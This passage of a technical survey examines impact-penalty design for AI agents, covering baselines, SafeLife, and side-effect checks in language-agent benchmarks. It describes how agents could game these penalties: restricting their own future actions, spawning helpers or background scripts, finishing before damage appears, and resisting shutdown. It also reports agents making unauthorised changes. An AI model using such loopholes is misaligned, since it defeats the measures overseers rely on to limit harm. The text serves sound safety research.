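This remedy can fail if impact is compared only once, at the end. Suppose the robot takes the vase off the belt at step 2 of 20 and earns 1 point for each step that the vase stays off. If $\beta = 5$ and the penalty counts absolute changes, leaving the vase off the belt earns $19 - 5 = 14$ points. Putting it back at step 20 earns 18, because the robot loses one point of reward but avoids the whole penalty, provided the comparison extends far enough into the future to include the vase breaking. The designer can prevent this by checking the task at the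 same moment as the impact. If the robot earns 19 points only when the vase is intact at the time of the comparison, leaving it off the belt earns 14 and putting it back earns 0.

Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to rewarding completed states. A reward large enough to prevent undoing may also make the agent ignore the side effects of those states. In the example, the 19 points for the vase could outweigh the penalty for blocking a fire exit while guarding the vase. Many tasks also have no completed state, because the agent earns rewards throughout the episode. And an agent that keeps earning rewards after finishing its task has a reason to avoid being switched off.

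Scoring the robot from outside weakens the objection about shutdown. The program that computes fitness can keep checking the vase after the robot is off, so the robot loses nothing by accepting shutdown after the rescue, though it still has a reason to avoid shutdown before then. The other two objections apply to an evolution strategy as much as to a reinforcement learner.

### Restarting the baseline after a reward

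For tasks where the designer can't change the reward in this way, Vika proposed restarting the inaction run whenever a reward arrives. The comparison for the first part of the episode ends at the reward, and the next inaction run begins from the state the robot has reached.

In the belt example, the baseline restarts as soon as the robot has rescued the vase. Doing nothing from there leaves the vase intact, so putting it back on the belt adds a penalty of 1. In the shopping example, the reward arrives only at the store, so the original baseline still applies when the robot leaves the house. Closing the door therefore lowers the penalty as before.

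The proposal assumes that rewards are rare and that the designer hasn't added intermediate rewards as hints. Suppose the robot also earns a point for picking up a parcel on the doorstep while the door is still open. The baseline restarts at that point, and the broken vase becomes the default outcome. Closing the door then no longer lowers the penalty, and if the penalty counts absolute changes, closing it adds 1. If a reward arrives at every step, the restarted baseline becomes the stepwise baseline and fails in the same way.

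An evolution strategy could use this method without changing its update. The program that scores an episode can find the states where rewards arrived, run one inaction rollout from each of them and one from the final state, and add up the comparisons. With three rewards, that takes a few rollouts per episode instead of hundreds.

### What a baseline can decide

One reader of Vika's post asked whether the baseline should include a judgement about the default outcome, so that an agent could freely depart from a terrible one. Vika replied that the baseline shows what happens by default, without implying that it should happen. Its purpose is to filter out effects that the agent didn't cause, and specifying what should happen would usually require human input for each environment.

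Stuart Armstrong objected that the red-light example needs some knowledge of what things mean to people, because killing a pedestrian is bad but startling a pigeon into the air is fine. Vika left that distinction to the deviation measure, since hitting a pedestrian removes more options than startling a pigeon. This answer depends heavily on the choice of auxiliary values. Turner pointed out in the same discussion that an agent's own attainable utilities would never be affected by vases it broke on the other side of the planet. Vika later agreed that impact measures probably need some information about what things mean to people. Changing the baseline can make a car brake for the pedestrian, but only if the auxiliary values reflect the pedestrian's death.

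### Dependence on elapsed time

The whole-episode baseline conflicts with the assumption in standard reinforcement learning methods that a reward depends only on the current state and action, which is part of what researchers call the Markov property. The stepwise baseline state depends only on the previous state and the noop, but the whole-episode baseline state depends on how many steps have passed. At step 3 of the inaction run the vase may still be on the belt, and at step 10 it may be in pieces. The same actual state can therefore have different penalties at different times.

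Vika suggested two ways to avoid this. The designer could draw one baseline state at random from the inaction run and use it throughout, or compute a single penalty at the start by comparing a rollout of the agent's policy with a rollout of inaction.

A commenter objected that the single penalty would depend on the agent's complete policy, which would do little to make reinforcement learning easier. Vika agreed about the purpose of the Markov property and suggested sampling rollouts of the policy, but noted that this requires a complete model of the environment. An inaction rollout requires only predictions of what happens after noops.

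Neither difficulty affects an evolution strategy that trains in a simulator. Its fitness score already depends on the complete policy, and the simulator is a complete model of the environment. The rollout of the agent's policy is the episode that the search has to run anyway. The scoring program has to keep track of time, but the search doesn't have to learn a value for each state. The penalty that Vika offered as a workaround for reinforcement learning is therefore a natural fitness term for black-box search.

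A reinforcement learner can receive a similar penalty step by step. *All's Well That Ends Well* (Griffin, Skalse and colleagues, 2022) proposes such a penalty and proves that its total depends only on the agent's final impact. In the version that Naiff and Goel describe, the penalty at each step is the discounted distance from the baseline after the action minus the distance before it. Opening the door adds to the total penalty, and closing it removes most or all of that amount. The agent can therefore receive frequent feedback and still be rewarded for undoing its effects.

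### Agents that restrict themselves

Armstrong raised a different objection in *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* (2020). He argued that the starting-state, whole-episode inaction and stepwise inaction baselines can all make an agent dynamically inconsistent, meaning that it would give up some reward now to restrict its own choices later. He worked through an example with the stepwise baseline, then extended the argument to the other two.

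In the example, a robot earns a reward for reaching a blue button, and the only auxiliary reward is for reaching a red one. The direct route to the blue button takes 8 steps and passes within 3 squares of the red button. A detour that stays farther away takes 46 steps. The direct route has an impact penalty because walking towards the red button and then away from it changes how easily the robot could reach that button.

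Now suppose that the robot can block itself from moving south, towards the red button, for a few turns. It incurs one penalty for doing so, but can then take the direct route without further penalties, because it couldn't take advantage of being closer to the red button. The robot wasn't going to move south anyway, so the restriction affects only the imagined robot whose prospects determine the penalty.

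Armstrong's follow-up, *Why is the impact penalty time-inconsistent?* (2020), traces the problem to the auxiliary values. These are calculated as if the agent will make the best possible use of its available actions, so it can lower its measured impact by changing which actions are available. A reader questioned whether such a "free action" makes sense if the designer's model of the environment doesn't already include it. If the model does include it, the robot's restriction is part of the state, but the agent still has the same incentive.

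A policy that the search fixes before the episode can't be inconsistent in Armstrong's sense, because the robot doesn't make a new plan halfway through that conflicts with the old one. But the loophole remains. The evolution strategy ranks complete controllers by their scores, so it will move towards controllers that block their own movement if doing so raises their fitness.

A single comparison at the end gives the robot fewer opportunities to lower its penalty by restricting itself. Suppose the auxiliary discount factor is 0.9 and the robot starts 7 steps from the red button, passes within 3 and finishes 7 steps away. The summed absolute penalty is about 0.50, which the robot could reduce by restricting itself, but the end-of-episode penalty is already 0. If the robot instead finishes 3 steps away, its attainable value rises from 0.48 to 0.73, and the end-of-episode penalty is 0.25. The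 robot can remove this penalty by blocking itself for four turns just before the comparison.

To prevent this, the designer could compute the auxiliary values for a standard robot placed in the final state, whatever the evolved robot has done to itself. In the off-switch test, however, the absolute penalty works only because shutdown lowers the auxiliary values. The standard robot's values would be about the same whether or not the evolved robot had been shut down, so the penalty for avoiding shutdown would largely disappear.

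### Helpers that keep working

A robot can also avoid the stepwise penalty by building a helper and then doing nothing, a case Armstrong analysed in *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures*. Once the helper exists, the robot chooses the noop at every step, so in a deterministic world its actual state and its stepwise baseline state are identical. The penalty is then zero under any deviation measure, however much the helper changes the world. A software agent could do the same more simply by starting a background script and then waiting.

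Suppose the robot builds the helper at step 1 and the helper breaks a vase at step 10. Five-step rollouts miss the broken vase, just as short rollouts missed the flood from the running tap. Rollouts that continue to the end of the episode detect it at step 1, while the whole-episode comparison detects it only when the episode ends.

In the discussion below the post, Krakovna argued that rollouts should handle the problem if the designer chooses auxiliary rewards that reflect the helper's actions. Armstrong answered that penalizing the robot for building the helper isn't enough unless that penalty is larger than the one for doing the task safely without a helper. Once the robot has a helper, it incurs no further penalty for the rest of the episode, and a capable helper could keep the auxiliary values close to their baseline while pursuing the task. Krakovna added that handing the driving to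 a helper would also let the robot avoid repeated penalties on a winding road, where a noop at almost any moment leads to a crash and stepwise rollouts can therefore penalize each turn of the wheel.

The whole-episode baseline solves the problem completely only if the deviation measure describes the world rather than the agent's own abilities. Armstrong's example is a measure from his earlier work with Levinstein, which compares the expected values of billions of variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka. Such a measure gives the same result whether the robot or its helper caused a change.

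Relative reachability and attainable utility measure what the agent itself can do. Naiff and Goel note that an agent can't avoid a penalty for losing abilities by building a helper, but it can avoid a penalty for gaining them this way. If the helper breaks the vase, the robot can no longer reach any state with an intact vase, and its score reflects the loss. If the helper takes control of the building, the robot's own abilities may stay the same. The agent could get a similar result by persuading a person to act for it. A designer worried about this could add auxiliary values that depend directly on the final state of the simulation, such as who can open which doors.

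## Measuring impact once, at the end of the episode

*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduces a test environment that computes a single safety score after the agent has finished. The score compares the end of the agent's episode with an equally long run in which the agent did nothing (the whole-episode inaction baseline). An evolution strategy could subtract this score directly from fitness, but Wainwright and Eckersley used it only for testing and trained their agents with a cruder penalty.

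### The SafeLife environment

A SafeLife level is a board of square cells, 26 by 26 in the benchmark levels, that wraps around at the edges. Some cells contain life and follow the rules of Conway's Game of Life. At every step, a dead cell comes alive if exactly three of the eight cells around it are alive, a living cell dies if fewer than two or more than three of the cells around it are alive, and every other cell stays as it is.

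The agent moves one square at a time and can create or destroy life in an adjacent cell. It earns 3 points for each living cell it adds to a blue goal area, 1 point for each red cell it removes, and 1 point for leaving through the exit. If a goal pattern later falls apart or red cells return, the agent loses those points.

Green patterns stand among the goals and have no effect on the reward, like the vase in the robot's room. Many are so fragile that an agent destroys them just by walking through. Some levels also contain spawners, which randomly create living cells in neighboring squares. The yellow patterns around a spawner change constantly and grow back if the agent disturbs them. A careful agent should therefore prefer to walk through yellow patterns rather than green ones, although both routes do similar damage at first.

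### Comparing two stretches of time

Suppose the agent finishes at step $t$. The scoring program takes a copy of the starting board and runs it for $t$ steps without the agent. It then lets both boards continue for another 1,000 steps and records every state. For each square $x$ and each type of cell $\alpha$, it calculates a density,

$$\rho_\alpha(x) = \frac{\text{number of recorded states in which } x \text{ holds } \alpha}{1000}.$$

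This produces two maps for each type of cell, one for the agent's board and one for the board without it. The difference between them is the earth-mover distance, the least total effort needed to rearrange one map into the other. Moving one unit of density by $D$ squares, counted along rows and columns, takes $\tanh(D/5)$ units of effort. If one map has more total density than the other, each extra unit adds 1 to the distance.

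Pushing a crate one square therefore scores 0.20, three squares 0.54, and ten squares 0.96. If the crate disappeared altogether, the score would be 1, so moving it far away counts nearly as much as destroying it.

The densities matter most for patterns that keep changing. A blinker is a row of three living cells that switches between horizontal and vertical at every step. Its centre has a density of 1, and each of the four squares next to the centre has a density of one half. If the agent delays the blinker by one step, two of its cells are each two squares from where they should be at any moment, so comparing single states would give a score of $2\tanh(0.4) = 0.76$. The delay doesn't change the densities, so the SafeLife score is 0.

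Suppose the agent removes one end of the blinker just before it leaves. A comparison at that moment would show one missing cell. But the other two cells now have only one living neighbour each, so they die at the next step. The density falls almost to zero on all five squares, and the score is close to 3. Sampling past the end of the episode detects this delayed effect without any inaction rollouts during the episode.

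Averaging also makes the comparison usable near spawners. Two runs with different random events soon differ in almost every yellow cell, even if the agent does nothing. Their average densities still roughly agree if 1,000 steps are enough for the pattern to pass through its typical states. Wainwright and Eckersley argue that 1,000 steps are enough in SafeLife, because most patterns settle down or regrow in far fewer.

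With 1,000 recorded states, noise still separates two inaction runs by a distance of about 10 per cent of the average number of randomly changing cells. A region with 20 living yellow cells would score about 2 even if the agent never went near it. The noise falls with the square root of the number of states, so reducing it to 1 per cent would take 100,000 states. A board without spawners has no noise, so an agent that does nothing there scores exactly 0.

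For a generation of 100 candidates that all start from the same board and run for 200 steps, the extra states add 100,000 simulated steps, plus 1,200 for one shared inaction run. This is about five times the 20,000 steps needed for the task itself. The 20-step rollouts described earlier add about 400,000 steps.

### Agents trained with a simpler penalty

Wainwright and Eckersley trained their agents with PPO. Early in training, agents without an impact penalty caused 30 to 50 per cent fewer side effects as they learned to concentrate on the goals. Further training made them faster but did not reduce their side effects further.

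Other agents received a penalty with a starting-state baseline. An agent lost $\lambda$ points each time a cell changed from its starting value and got $\lambda$ points back each time a cell returned to that value. The penalty excluded cells that held the agent or its goals.

The refund makes the step penalties cancel, as the signed differences did earlier. Without discounting, they add up to $\lambda N_T$, where $N_T$ is the number of cells that differ from the starting board at the end. An evolution strategy could get the same total by counting the changed cells once, at the end. For the PPO agents the equivalence was only approximate, because they used a discount factor of 0.97. At that rate, a refund that arrives 50 steps after the loss offsets only 22 per cent of it.

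The table shows results for removing red cells, averaged over 100 benchmark levels. Performance is the share of possible points the agent earned, and damage is the earth-mover distance divided by the quantity of patterns it could have affected.

| $\lambda$ | Still levels: performance | Still levels: green damage | Spawner levels: performance | Spawner levels: green damage | Spawner levels: yellow damage |
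|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.76 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.21 | 0.70 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
| 1.0 | 0.70 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.49 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

On still levels, setting $\lambda = 1$ cut green damage by about a third and lowered performance only slightly. Creating patterns was harder. Between $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 1$, performance on that task fell from 0.48 to 0.42 and green damage from 0.35 to 0.21. As $\lambda$ rose further, the agents did less and less, and many episodes ran to the 1,000-step limit.

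The penalty failed on levels with spawners. At $\lambda = 0.5$, yellow damage rose from 0.09, about the noise level, to 0.91. The agents were destroying the spawners because every new yellow cell counted as a change from the starting board. Agents interfered in the same way when they took the sushi from the conveyor belt. In levels where the agent only had to walk to the exit past oscillating and random patterns, a penalty of just 0.1 reduced the share of completed levels from 64 to 6.7 per cent and left green damage roughly unchanged.

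Part of this failure comes from the way the agents learned. They played levels in a continuous stream, and the random growth of yellow cells produced large losses soon after each level began. Wainwright and Eckersley report that this discouraged the agents from starting new levels. An evolution strategy that scores every candidate on the same level would not have this problem, since a loss that all candidates share cancels when the algorithm subtracts the generation's mean.

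Candidates would still have a reason to destroy spawners. If a spawner fills 30 empty squares by the end and $\lambda = 0.5$, a candidate gains 15 points by destroying it early, as much as it would by removing 15 red cells. With an inaction baseline, destroying the spawner would raise the measured impact, because the yellow cells are present in the comparison run.

Wainwright and Eckersley chose not to train on the better measure because they wanted to know whether agents could learn to avoid side effects in general. An agent trained on the test measure may learn only to satisfy that measure. The reported safety score also counts only green cells, so training on it would tell the agent what to protect. They also considered a full simulation of the environment suitable for testing but not for training agents.

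These are good reasons for a benchmark, but they aren't objections to end-of-episode scores in general. A designer with a simulator could train on the earth-mover distance, weighting all colours equally, and use a different measure for the final test. A second measure would be essential, because an evolution strategy will find whatever the training measure doesn't count.

### Training on steps, judging by episodes

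Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020), in *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, trained agents on step-by-step impact but evaluated them by the side effects that SafeLife measures after the episode. Their method trains a safe agent on its own set of levels, rewarding it only for low impact at each step. A separate task agent learns from the ordinary reward, with an extra loss that grows as its action probabilities move away from the safe agent's in the same state.

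They compared this method with an agent that had the step penalty subtracted from its reward. On still levels the two did about equally well. When the task was to remove patterns from a changing board, the agent with the step penalty did little damage but never learned the task, while every version of the two-agent method learned it, even when the safe agent had trained only on creating patterns on still boards. When the task was to create patterns on a changing board, the two-agent method finished faster if both agents trained together, but a safe agent from another task gave no advantage over the step penalty.

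Miret and colleagues warn that the results depend strongly on the weights. They used a single penalty weight of 0.3 throughout, so the simpler agent might have done better with a different one. None of the agents trained on the post-episode score, so the experiments show that step-by-step feedback can produce good post-episode scores, but not whether training on those scores alone would have been enough.

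One part of the procedure already resembles black-box search. Every 100,000 steps, Miret and colleagues ran the current agent on a fixed set of test levels and kept it as the new champion only if it outscored the old one. An evolution strategy could also use the safe agent, by averaging the difference between its action probabilities and the task agent's over an episode and subtracting that average from fitness. But the safe agent has no task and can get a perfect score on a still board by standing still, so too much weight on matching it would make the task agent passive.

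### Harm that the final state doesn't show

Suppose four robots work in the same building, in episodes of at most 200 steps. An auxiliary value stays at 10 as long as a robot does nothing.

One robot parks in front of a fire exit for 150 steps, which lowers the value to 4, and moves away before the end. Another breaks a vase after step 190, which permanently lowers the value to 7. A third turns on a tap at step 20 and finishes its task at step 40, which ends its episode. The floor floods after step 50, and the value falls to 2. The last robot briefly lowers the value to 8 by blocking a doorway for two steps as it passes through.

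The table compares four ways of scoring them. For the last three, the simulation continues with noops until step 250, whenever the robot finished.

| Robot | At the end of its own episode | At step 250 | Largest change up to step 250 | Average change over 250 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the fire exit | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3.6 |
| Breaks the vase | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0.72 |
| Leaves the tap running | 0 | 8 | 8 | 6.4 |
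| Passes through the doorway | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.02 |

A comparison at the end of each robot's own episode misses the flood because the robot leaves before it happens. If the robot had stayed until step 60, it would have scored 8. A search that uses this score will therefore favour controllers that finish before their damage appears, and the task reward usually favours them too. Comparing every candidate at the same fixed step removes this advantage, as long as the simulation continues after the robot has finished. The comparison still misses damage that appears after step 250.

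Looking further ahead doesn't help with the fire exit. Blocking it was harmful while it lasted, because a fire could have broken out, but it left no trace in the final state. The largest change does reveal the blockage. However, once the robot has blocked the exit, its score will be 6 whether or not it moves away, so this measure gives it no reason to move. The largest change also exaggerates noise. If each of 250 independent comparisons has a standard error of 1, the largest will be about 3 even for a robot that did nothing.

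The average is the running comparison divided by the number of steps. It reflects how long the robot blocked the exit and gives the doorway almost no weight, but it still penalises late damage less than early damage. Breaking the vase after step 190 scores 0.72, while breaking it after step 10 would score 2.88.

Adding the average to the comparison at step 250 gives 3.6 for the fire exit, 3.72 for the vase, 14.4 for the tap and 0.02 for the doorway. With this sum, a robot lowers its penalty by clearing the exit sooner, and it can't avoid most of the penalty for the vase by breaking it later. The designer can estimate the average from a few randomly chosen steps, much as Vika suggested for the running comparison.

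Shared random seeds help less here than they did with the gusts of wind. The robot couldn't influence the wind, so the gusts were the same in both runs. Near a SafeLife spawner, changing one cell can make the two runs diverge completely, even with the same random numbers. A candidate that never touches the yellow patterns scores exactly 0, while one that touches a single yellow cell gets the full 10 per cent of noise. Shared seeds are still useful, but in a chaotic world the designer also needs to average over time or over several runs.

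### When finishing the task destroys all value

In the gridworlds of Turner and colleagues, all auxiliary values drop to zero at the goal, so their agents never finish the task when $\lambda$ is above 1. If the designer measures impact only at the end of the episode, this drop also means the penalty doesn't reflect anything else the agent did. Suppose the auxiliary values add up to 20 after a run of inaction, and the designer divides the penalty by that sum. Any agent that reaches the goal then ends with auxiliary values of 0 and a penalty of 1, whether or not it broke anything.

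| Robot | Penalty | Fitness at $\lambda = 0.67$ | Fitness at $\lambda = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaches the goal, breaks nothing | 1 | 0.33 | −0.5 |
| Reaches the goal, destroys a quarter of the value | 1 | 0.33 | −0.5 |
| Stands still | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Never reaches the goal, destroys a quarter of the value | 0.25 | −0.17 | −0.375 |

At $\lambda = 0.67$, the search gives the careful robot and the careless one the same score. At $\lambda = 1.5$, it gives a robot that does damage and fails at the job a higher score than one that does the job perfectly.

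If the designer calculates the auxiliary values as if the robot could keep acting after reaching the goal, the careful robot's penalty drops to 0 and the careless robot's to 0.25. The scoring program must not assume the robot could keep acting after a shutdown, because the penalty for disabling the off-switch depends on shutdown lowering the auxiliary values. So the program has to record whether the episode ended because the run was over or because someone switched the robot off.

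### Final-state checks for software agents

Tests of language-model agents already check for side effects in the final state. This is easy in software because a program can copy a database before the agent starts and compare the copy with the database at the end. AppWorld, a 2024 benchmark that simulates everyday apps, checks both whether the agent did the task and which parts of the database it changed.

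Several later benchmarks do something similar. *CFAgentBench* (2026), which covers construction finance, takes snapshots before and after each run and checks the differences against lists of expected and forbidden changes. *STAGE-Claw* (2026) counts a run as successful only if the final state contains the requested changes and preserves what was already there. *OpenApps* (2025) gives its reward function access to the complete state of every app.

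*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) uses the strictest rule. Its benchmark has 224 tasks in copies of Slack, Box, Linear and Google Calendar. Each task lists the changes it requires and the fields that may vary, such as timestamps, and any other change makes the run fail. This is a starting-state baseline, which works here because the agent is the only source of change in its sandbox. The rule is also a hard constraint rather than a penalty that can be traded against reward. It suits tasks like moving a meeting, where the designer can list every necessary change, but not a robot working in an office, which will always move something that isn't on the list.

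The baseline becomes harder to choose when the software changes by itself. In *EnvOS*, Kadu, Gopal and colleagues (2026) test agents in workplaces where records change during the task. In one test, the agent looks up the location of a clinic session, and the location changes before the agent books. Claude Opus 5 succeeded on none of 16 such tasks when it got no further information, and on 15 of 16 when the booking page showed the new location.

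A comparison with the starting state would wrongly attribute the new location to the agent. A comparison with inaction would do the same, because the environment changes the location only after the agent has viewed the old one and sent another request, which an inactive agent would never do. The scoring program therefore needs EnvOS's record of the changes the environment itself made.

Even a careful final-state check can miss side effects. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) took correct solutions, added one unwanted change to each and ran the benchmarks' own checks. One AppWorld task asks the agent to send payment requests to coworkers who owe money for a dinner. A solution that sent one request twice still passed, because the tests matched requests to people without counting the requests. In 5 of 16 task templates, repeating an action could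 change additional data, and the tests for 2 of those 5 accepted the extra change. Adding a count to the tests fixed both.

The gap affects training as well as testing. Abrich identifies three reinforcement learning methods whose training tasks include the dinner task, and all three would give the duplicate request full reward. Training therefore wouldn't correct duplicates, though it wouldn't encourage them. Abrich suggests comparing the whole final state with the expected one and perhaps subtracting the difference from the reward, citing relative reachability and attainable utility.

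Frequent checks can still miss side effects in WorkArena, a benchmark for browser tasks. A script on the page sets a flag when the agent fills in a field it should have left alone, but submitting the form usually clears the flag. A single check after submission passed all 36 runs in which the agent filled in an extra field. Checking after every entry caught 16 of 24 such runs and missed the 8 in which the agent filled in a text or reference field last. The extra value was present in the saved record, so comparing the whole record at the end could have found it.

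### What only the record of actions shows

Some harm leaves no trace in the final state, so *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) examines every change an agent makes during an episode. Its benchmark covers email, calendars and support tickets, and lists which changes the user has authorised. If an agent cancels the wrong meeting and then restores it, the calendar may look the same before and after, but this method still counts the unauthorised cancellation. Among runs that achieved the user's goal, 12.8 per cent included an unauthorised change. The figure is 4.1 per cent if ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question first, are excluded. About half of the runs with unauthorised changes affected someone outside the workspace, for instance through an email to a customer, which nobody can take back.

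Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, studied customer-service agents in τ-bench, which mainly checks whether the database ends in the right state. Depending on the model and the type of task, between 27 and 78 per cent of the successes involved a violation such as misstating company policy or ignoring a customer's stated wishes. A language model judged the violations, so the exact figures depend on its judgement. Many of the violations don't change the environment, so no impact penalty on the database would reduce them.

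*Widening Harm Evaluation Coverage with a Judge That Reads the World* (Setia, Neekhra and Gupta, 2026) compared the two kinds of evidence using two judges with the same language model and the same definitions of harm. One judge read the agent's actions and messages, while the other could inspect only the computer the agent left behind. Harm was confirmed in 127 episodes.

| Who found the harm | Episodes |
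|---|---|
| Both judges | 66 |
| Only the judge of the final state | 33 |
| Only the judge of the actions | 10 |
| Neither | 18 |

Overall, the final state revealed 78 per cent of the harm, compared with 60 per cent for the actions. This favours an end-of-episode score, although the actions revealed slightly more in one of the three test environments. Most of the harm that only the actions revealed came from agents that obeyed a harmful instruction without altering anything on the computer.

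Two of the failures match problems described above. In one, the agent had installed a program to record keystrokes, but the program had not yet had any visible effect when the judge looked. Continuing the simulation would help here. In the other, the agent had deleted documents, and the judge couldn't tell a deleted file from one that had never existed. A copy of the starting state would help with that. Judging by the final state also produced more false alarms, in 14 of 86 harmless episodes compared with 6 when judging by the actions.

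### A leaderboard that penalised success

VLA-Arena, a public leaderboard for robot-control models, adds up two kinds of safety penalty. It penalizes contact with an obstacle at every step, and it adds 10 points for a fallen object once, when the episode ends. Jiang (2026), in *Rewarding Success as Risk*, found that the released scoring program applied the fallen-object penalty only if the robot had completed its task.

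The program also had the wrong baseline. It checked whether an object had fallen by comparing its position with a stored reference, but the reference didn't match the object's starting position. In some levels, the program saved the reference and then rearranged the scene. In others, the reference was about 7 centimetres too high. When Jiang ran a policy that never moved the robot, the program counted 87 per cent of the teapots it checked, and all the objects in the static levels, as fallen.

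Together, the two faults made the safety cost penalize success. Jiang recorded episodes from two models, π0 and SmolVLA, and scored each recording with both the released program and its current replacement.

| | π0 | SmolVLA |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 89% | 36% |
| Average cost, released program | 6.4 | 3.9 |
| Average cost, current program | 1.1 | 15.3 |

Under the released program, π0 looked more dangerous than SmolVLA because it succeeded more often. Without the penalty for fallen objects, the difference between the models almost vanished. Under the current program, SmolVLA looks more dangerous, but nearly all of the difference comes from failed episodes, in which it had far more contact with obstacles. Jiang doesn't accept either ranking as a valid measure of safety. Of the 30 leaderboard entries, 26 have scores consistent with the released program.

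In one group of levels, the false penalty averaged 20 points per success. An evolution strategy that awarded 10 points for completing the task and subtracted this penalty would select robots that fail. To prevent this, a designer can compute the penalty from the final state at the same fixed step whether or not the robot succeeded, and report penalties separately for successes and failures. Scoring the inaction policy before training would have exposed the wrong baseline, because a robot that never moves should have an impact of zero.

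## Obtaining auxiliary values without step-by-step value learning

Comparing states only once per episode reduces the number of auxiliary values a designer needs, but doesn't eliminate them. In the Box environment, for example, the box ends up one square from where it started whether the robot pushes it right or into the corner, but the two outcomes differ in what the robot could do next. To score that difference by relative reachability or attainable utility, the designer has to estimate what the robot could achieve from its final state and from the final state of the inaction run.

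Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022), in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, give a theoretical reason for estimating these values only at the end. Their agent is uncertain about its reward function until the designer reveals the correct one. They prove that its expected return is the reward it collects before that moment plus the average value it can still attain from the state it has reached. If the designer always reveals the correct reward at the end of the episode, only the final state's attainable values matter. This sum has no inaction baseline, though, so it also rewards an agent for gaining abilities that its task doesn't require.

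With 100 candidates and thirty auxiliary rewards, averaging over rollouts at every step took 24 million value estimates per generation. A single comparison at the end of each run takes only 3,030, which covers the 100 final states and one shared inaction run.

### Learning values from single steps

In their gridworlds, Turner and colleagues learned auxiliary values by temporal-difference learning, which corrects an estimate after every step with the help of the estimate for the next state. When the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and reaches $s'$, the update for auxiliary reward $R_i$ is

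$$Q_i(s,a) \leftarrow Q_i(s,a) + \alpha\Big[R_i(s,a) + \gamma \max_{a'} Q_i(s',a') - Q_i(s,a)\Big],$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. Each step updates all the auxiliary functions at once, whichever goal the agent was pursuing.

Suppose $R_i$ gives 1 point for every step that begins with a whole vase, $\gamma = 0.9$, $\alpha = 1$ and all estimates start at 0. If the agent keeps doing nothing, the first three updates raise the estimate to 1, 1.9 and 2.71, and it comes within 1 per cent of the correct value, 10, after 44 updates. At $\gamma = 0.996$ the correct value is 250, and getting that close takes about 1,150 updates. In Turner and colleagues' crate environment, agents did best at a $\gamma$ of about 0.996 and worse as $\gamma$ approached 1, because the auxiliary values became harder to learn.

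Relative reachability needs a reachability value for every pair of states. Krakovna and colleagues began by treating all states as unreachable from one another, then looked for new routes after each step. Suppose the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, and the program has already found a four-step route from $x$ to $s$ and a three-step route from $s'$ to $y$. Together these make an eight-step route from $x$ to $y$. With a discount of 0.99 per step, the program raises the reachability of $y$ from $x$ to at least $0.99^8$, or about 0.92. The method assumes the world is deterministic.

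A robot in a room with 50 squares and ten vases has $50 \times 2^{10} = 51{,}200$ possible states, which form 2.6 billion pairs whose reachability could be stored. Storing thirty Q-functions with five actions takes 7.7 million numbers. An eleventh vase doubles the size of the Q-functions and quadruples the number of pairs. An end-of-episode score narrows this gap because it uses only the reachabilities from 101 final states, about 5.2 million numbers per generation. Computing them still requires searching every state, and each additional vase doubles the number of states.

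Krakovna and colleagues suggest reducing the number of pairs by averaging over a set of representative states. They also define a version for worlds too large for the agent to reach any exact target. This version gives partial credit, counting a state at distance $\delta$ from the target as $e^{-\delta}$. They tested neither idea.

### How many random rewards are enough

In the crate environment, five random auxiliary rewards were enough. A simplified calculation suggests why so few can work. With $\gamma$ close to 1, the attainable value of a random reward depends mostly on the best reachable state, because the agent can go there and stay. If an action puts half of all states out of reach, each reward's best state has a 1 in 2 chance of being among them, so the chance that all five best states remain reachable and the loss goes undetected is 1 in 32. If the action puts only 1 per cent of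 states out of reach, that chance is 95 per cent with five rewards and still 74 per cent with thirty.

The loss is also small compared with the values themselves. If 100 states have random rewards between 0 and 1, the highest reward averages 0.990, and if only 50 of the states remain, it averages 0.980. At $\gamma = 0.996$, losing half of the states therefore lowers the attainable value by about 2.4 points out of 250. A table with one entry per state can represent this difference, but a neural network's errors may be larger than that.

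In the 2022 paper, Turner and colleagues used random reward functions to compare two agents after ten steps. They trained one with the stepwise penalty and computed the best policy without a penalty for the other. They scored each agent on 1,000 new random reward functions by adding the discounted reward it had collected to the most it could still obtain from its current state, which a solver computed exactly. In the crate environment, the penalised agent scored higher on 78 per cent of the functions. In the environment with the pacing human, it scored higher on only 49 per cent. Its median lead there was −0.03 points, but its mean lead was 1.22 because it scored much higher on a few functions. The team couldn't explain why the environments differed. In the second environment, a search that ranked candidates by this score under one random function would place the unpenalised agent first about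 half the time, even with exact values.

### One learned reward in SafeLife

SafeLife levels have billions of states, so learning values for a reward that varies arbitrarily from state to state would take far too much data. Turner and colleagues instead used a reward based on a compressed description of the board. They let the agent move at random for 100,000 steps and trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then reconstructs it, to describe each board by one number. That number was the only auxiliary reward. They then trained a value network for a million steps to estimate the attainable utility for this reward. Finally, they froze the value network and trained the agent with the penalty for 3.9 million steps, raising $\lambda$ from 0.001 to 0.1. On the task with spawners, agents trained first on easier boards.

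The agents were evaluated on the levels they had trained on, which were generated in sets of eight. The table compares their results with those of a PPO agent without a penalty. Side effects are changes to green patterns at the end of the episode.

| Task | Task reward | Side effects, share of the unpenalized agent's |
|---|---|---|
| Create patterns, still board | higher | 28% |
| Create patterns, still board with more green cells | lower | 63% |
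| Create patterns, board with spawners | 11% higher | 39% |
| Remove red cells, still board | about equal | about 75% |

The method therefore left most of the side effects on two of the four tasks. In a separate experiment with three other sets of levels for the first task, the same settings left just over half of the side effects. Training on more levels tended to increase side effects, and when $\lambda$ rose well above 0.5, the agents stopped moving. A reward that weighted the pixels at random, with no autoencoder, cut side effects by 48 per cent on the boards with spawners but only slightly elsewhere.

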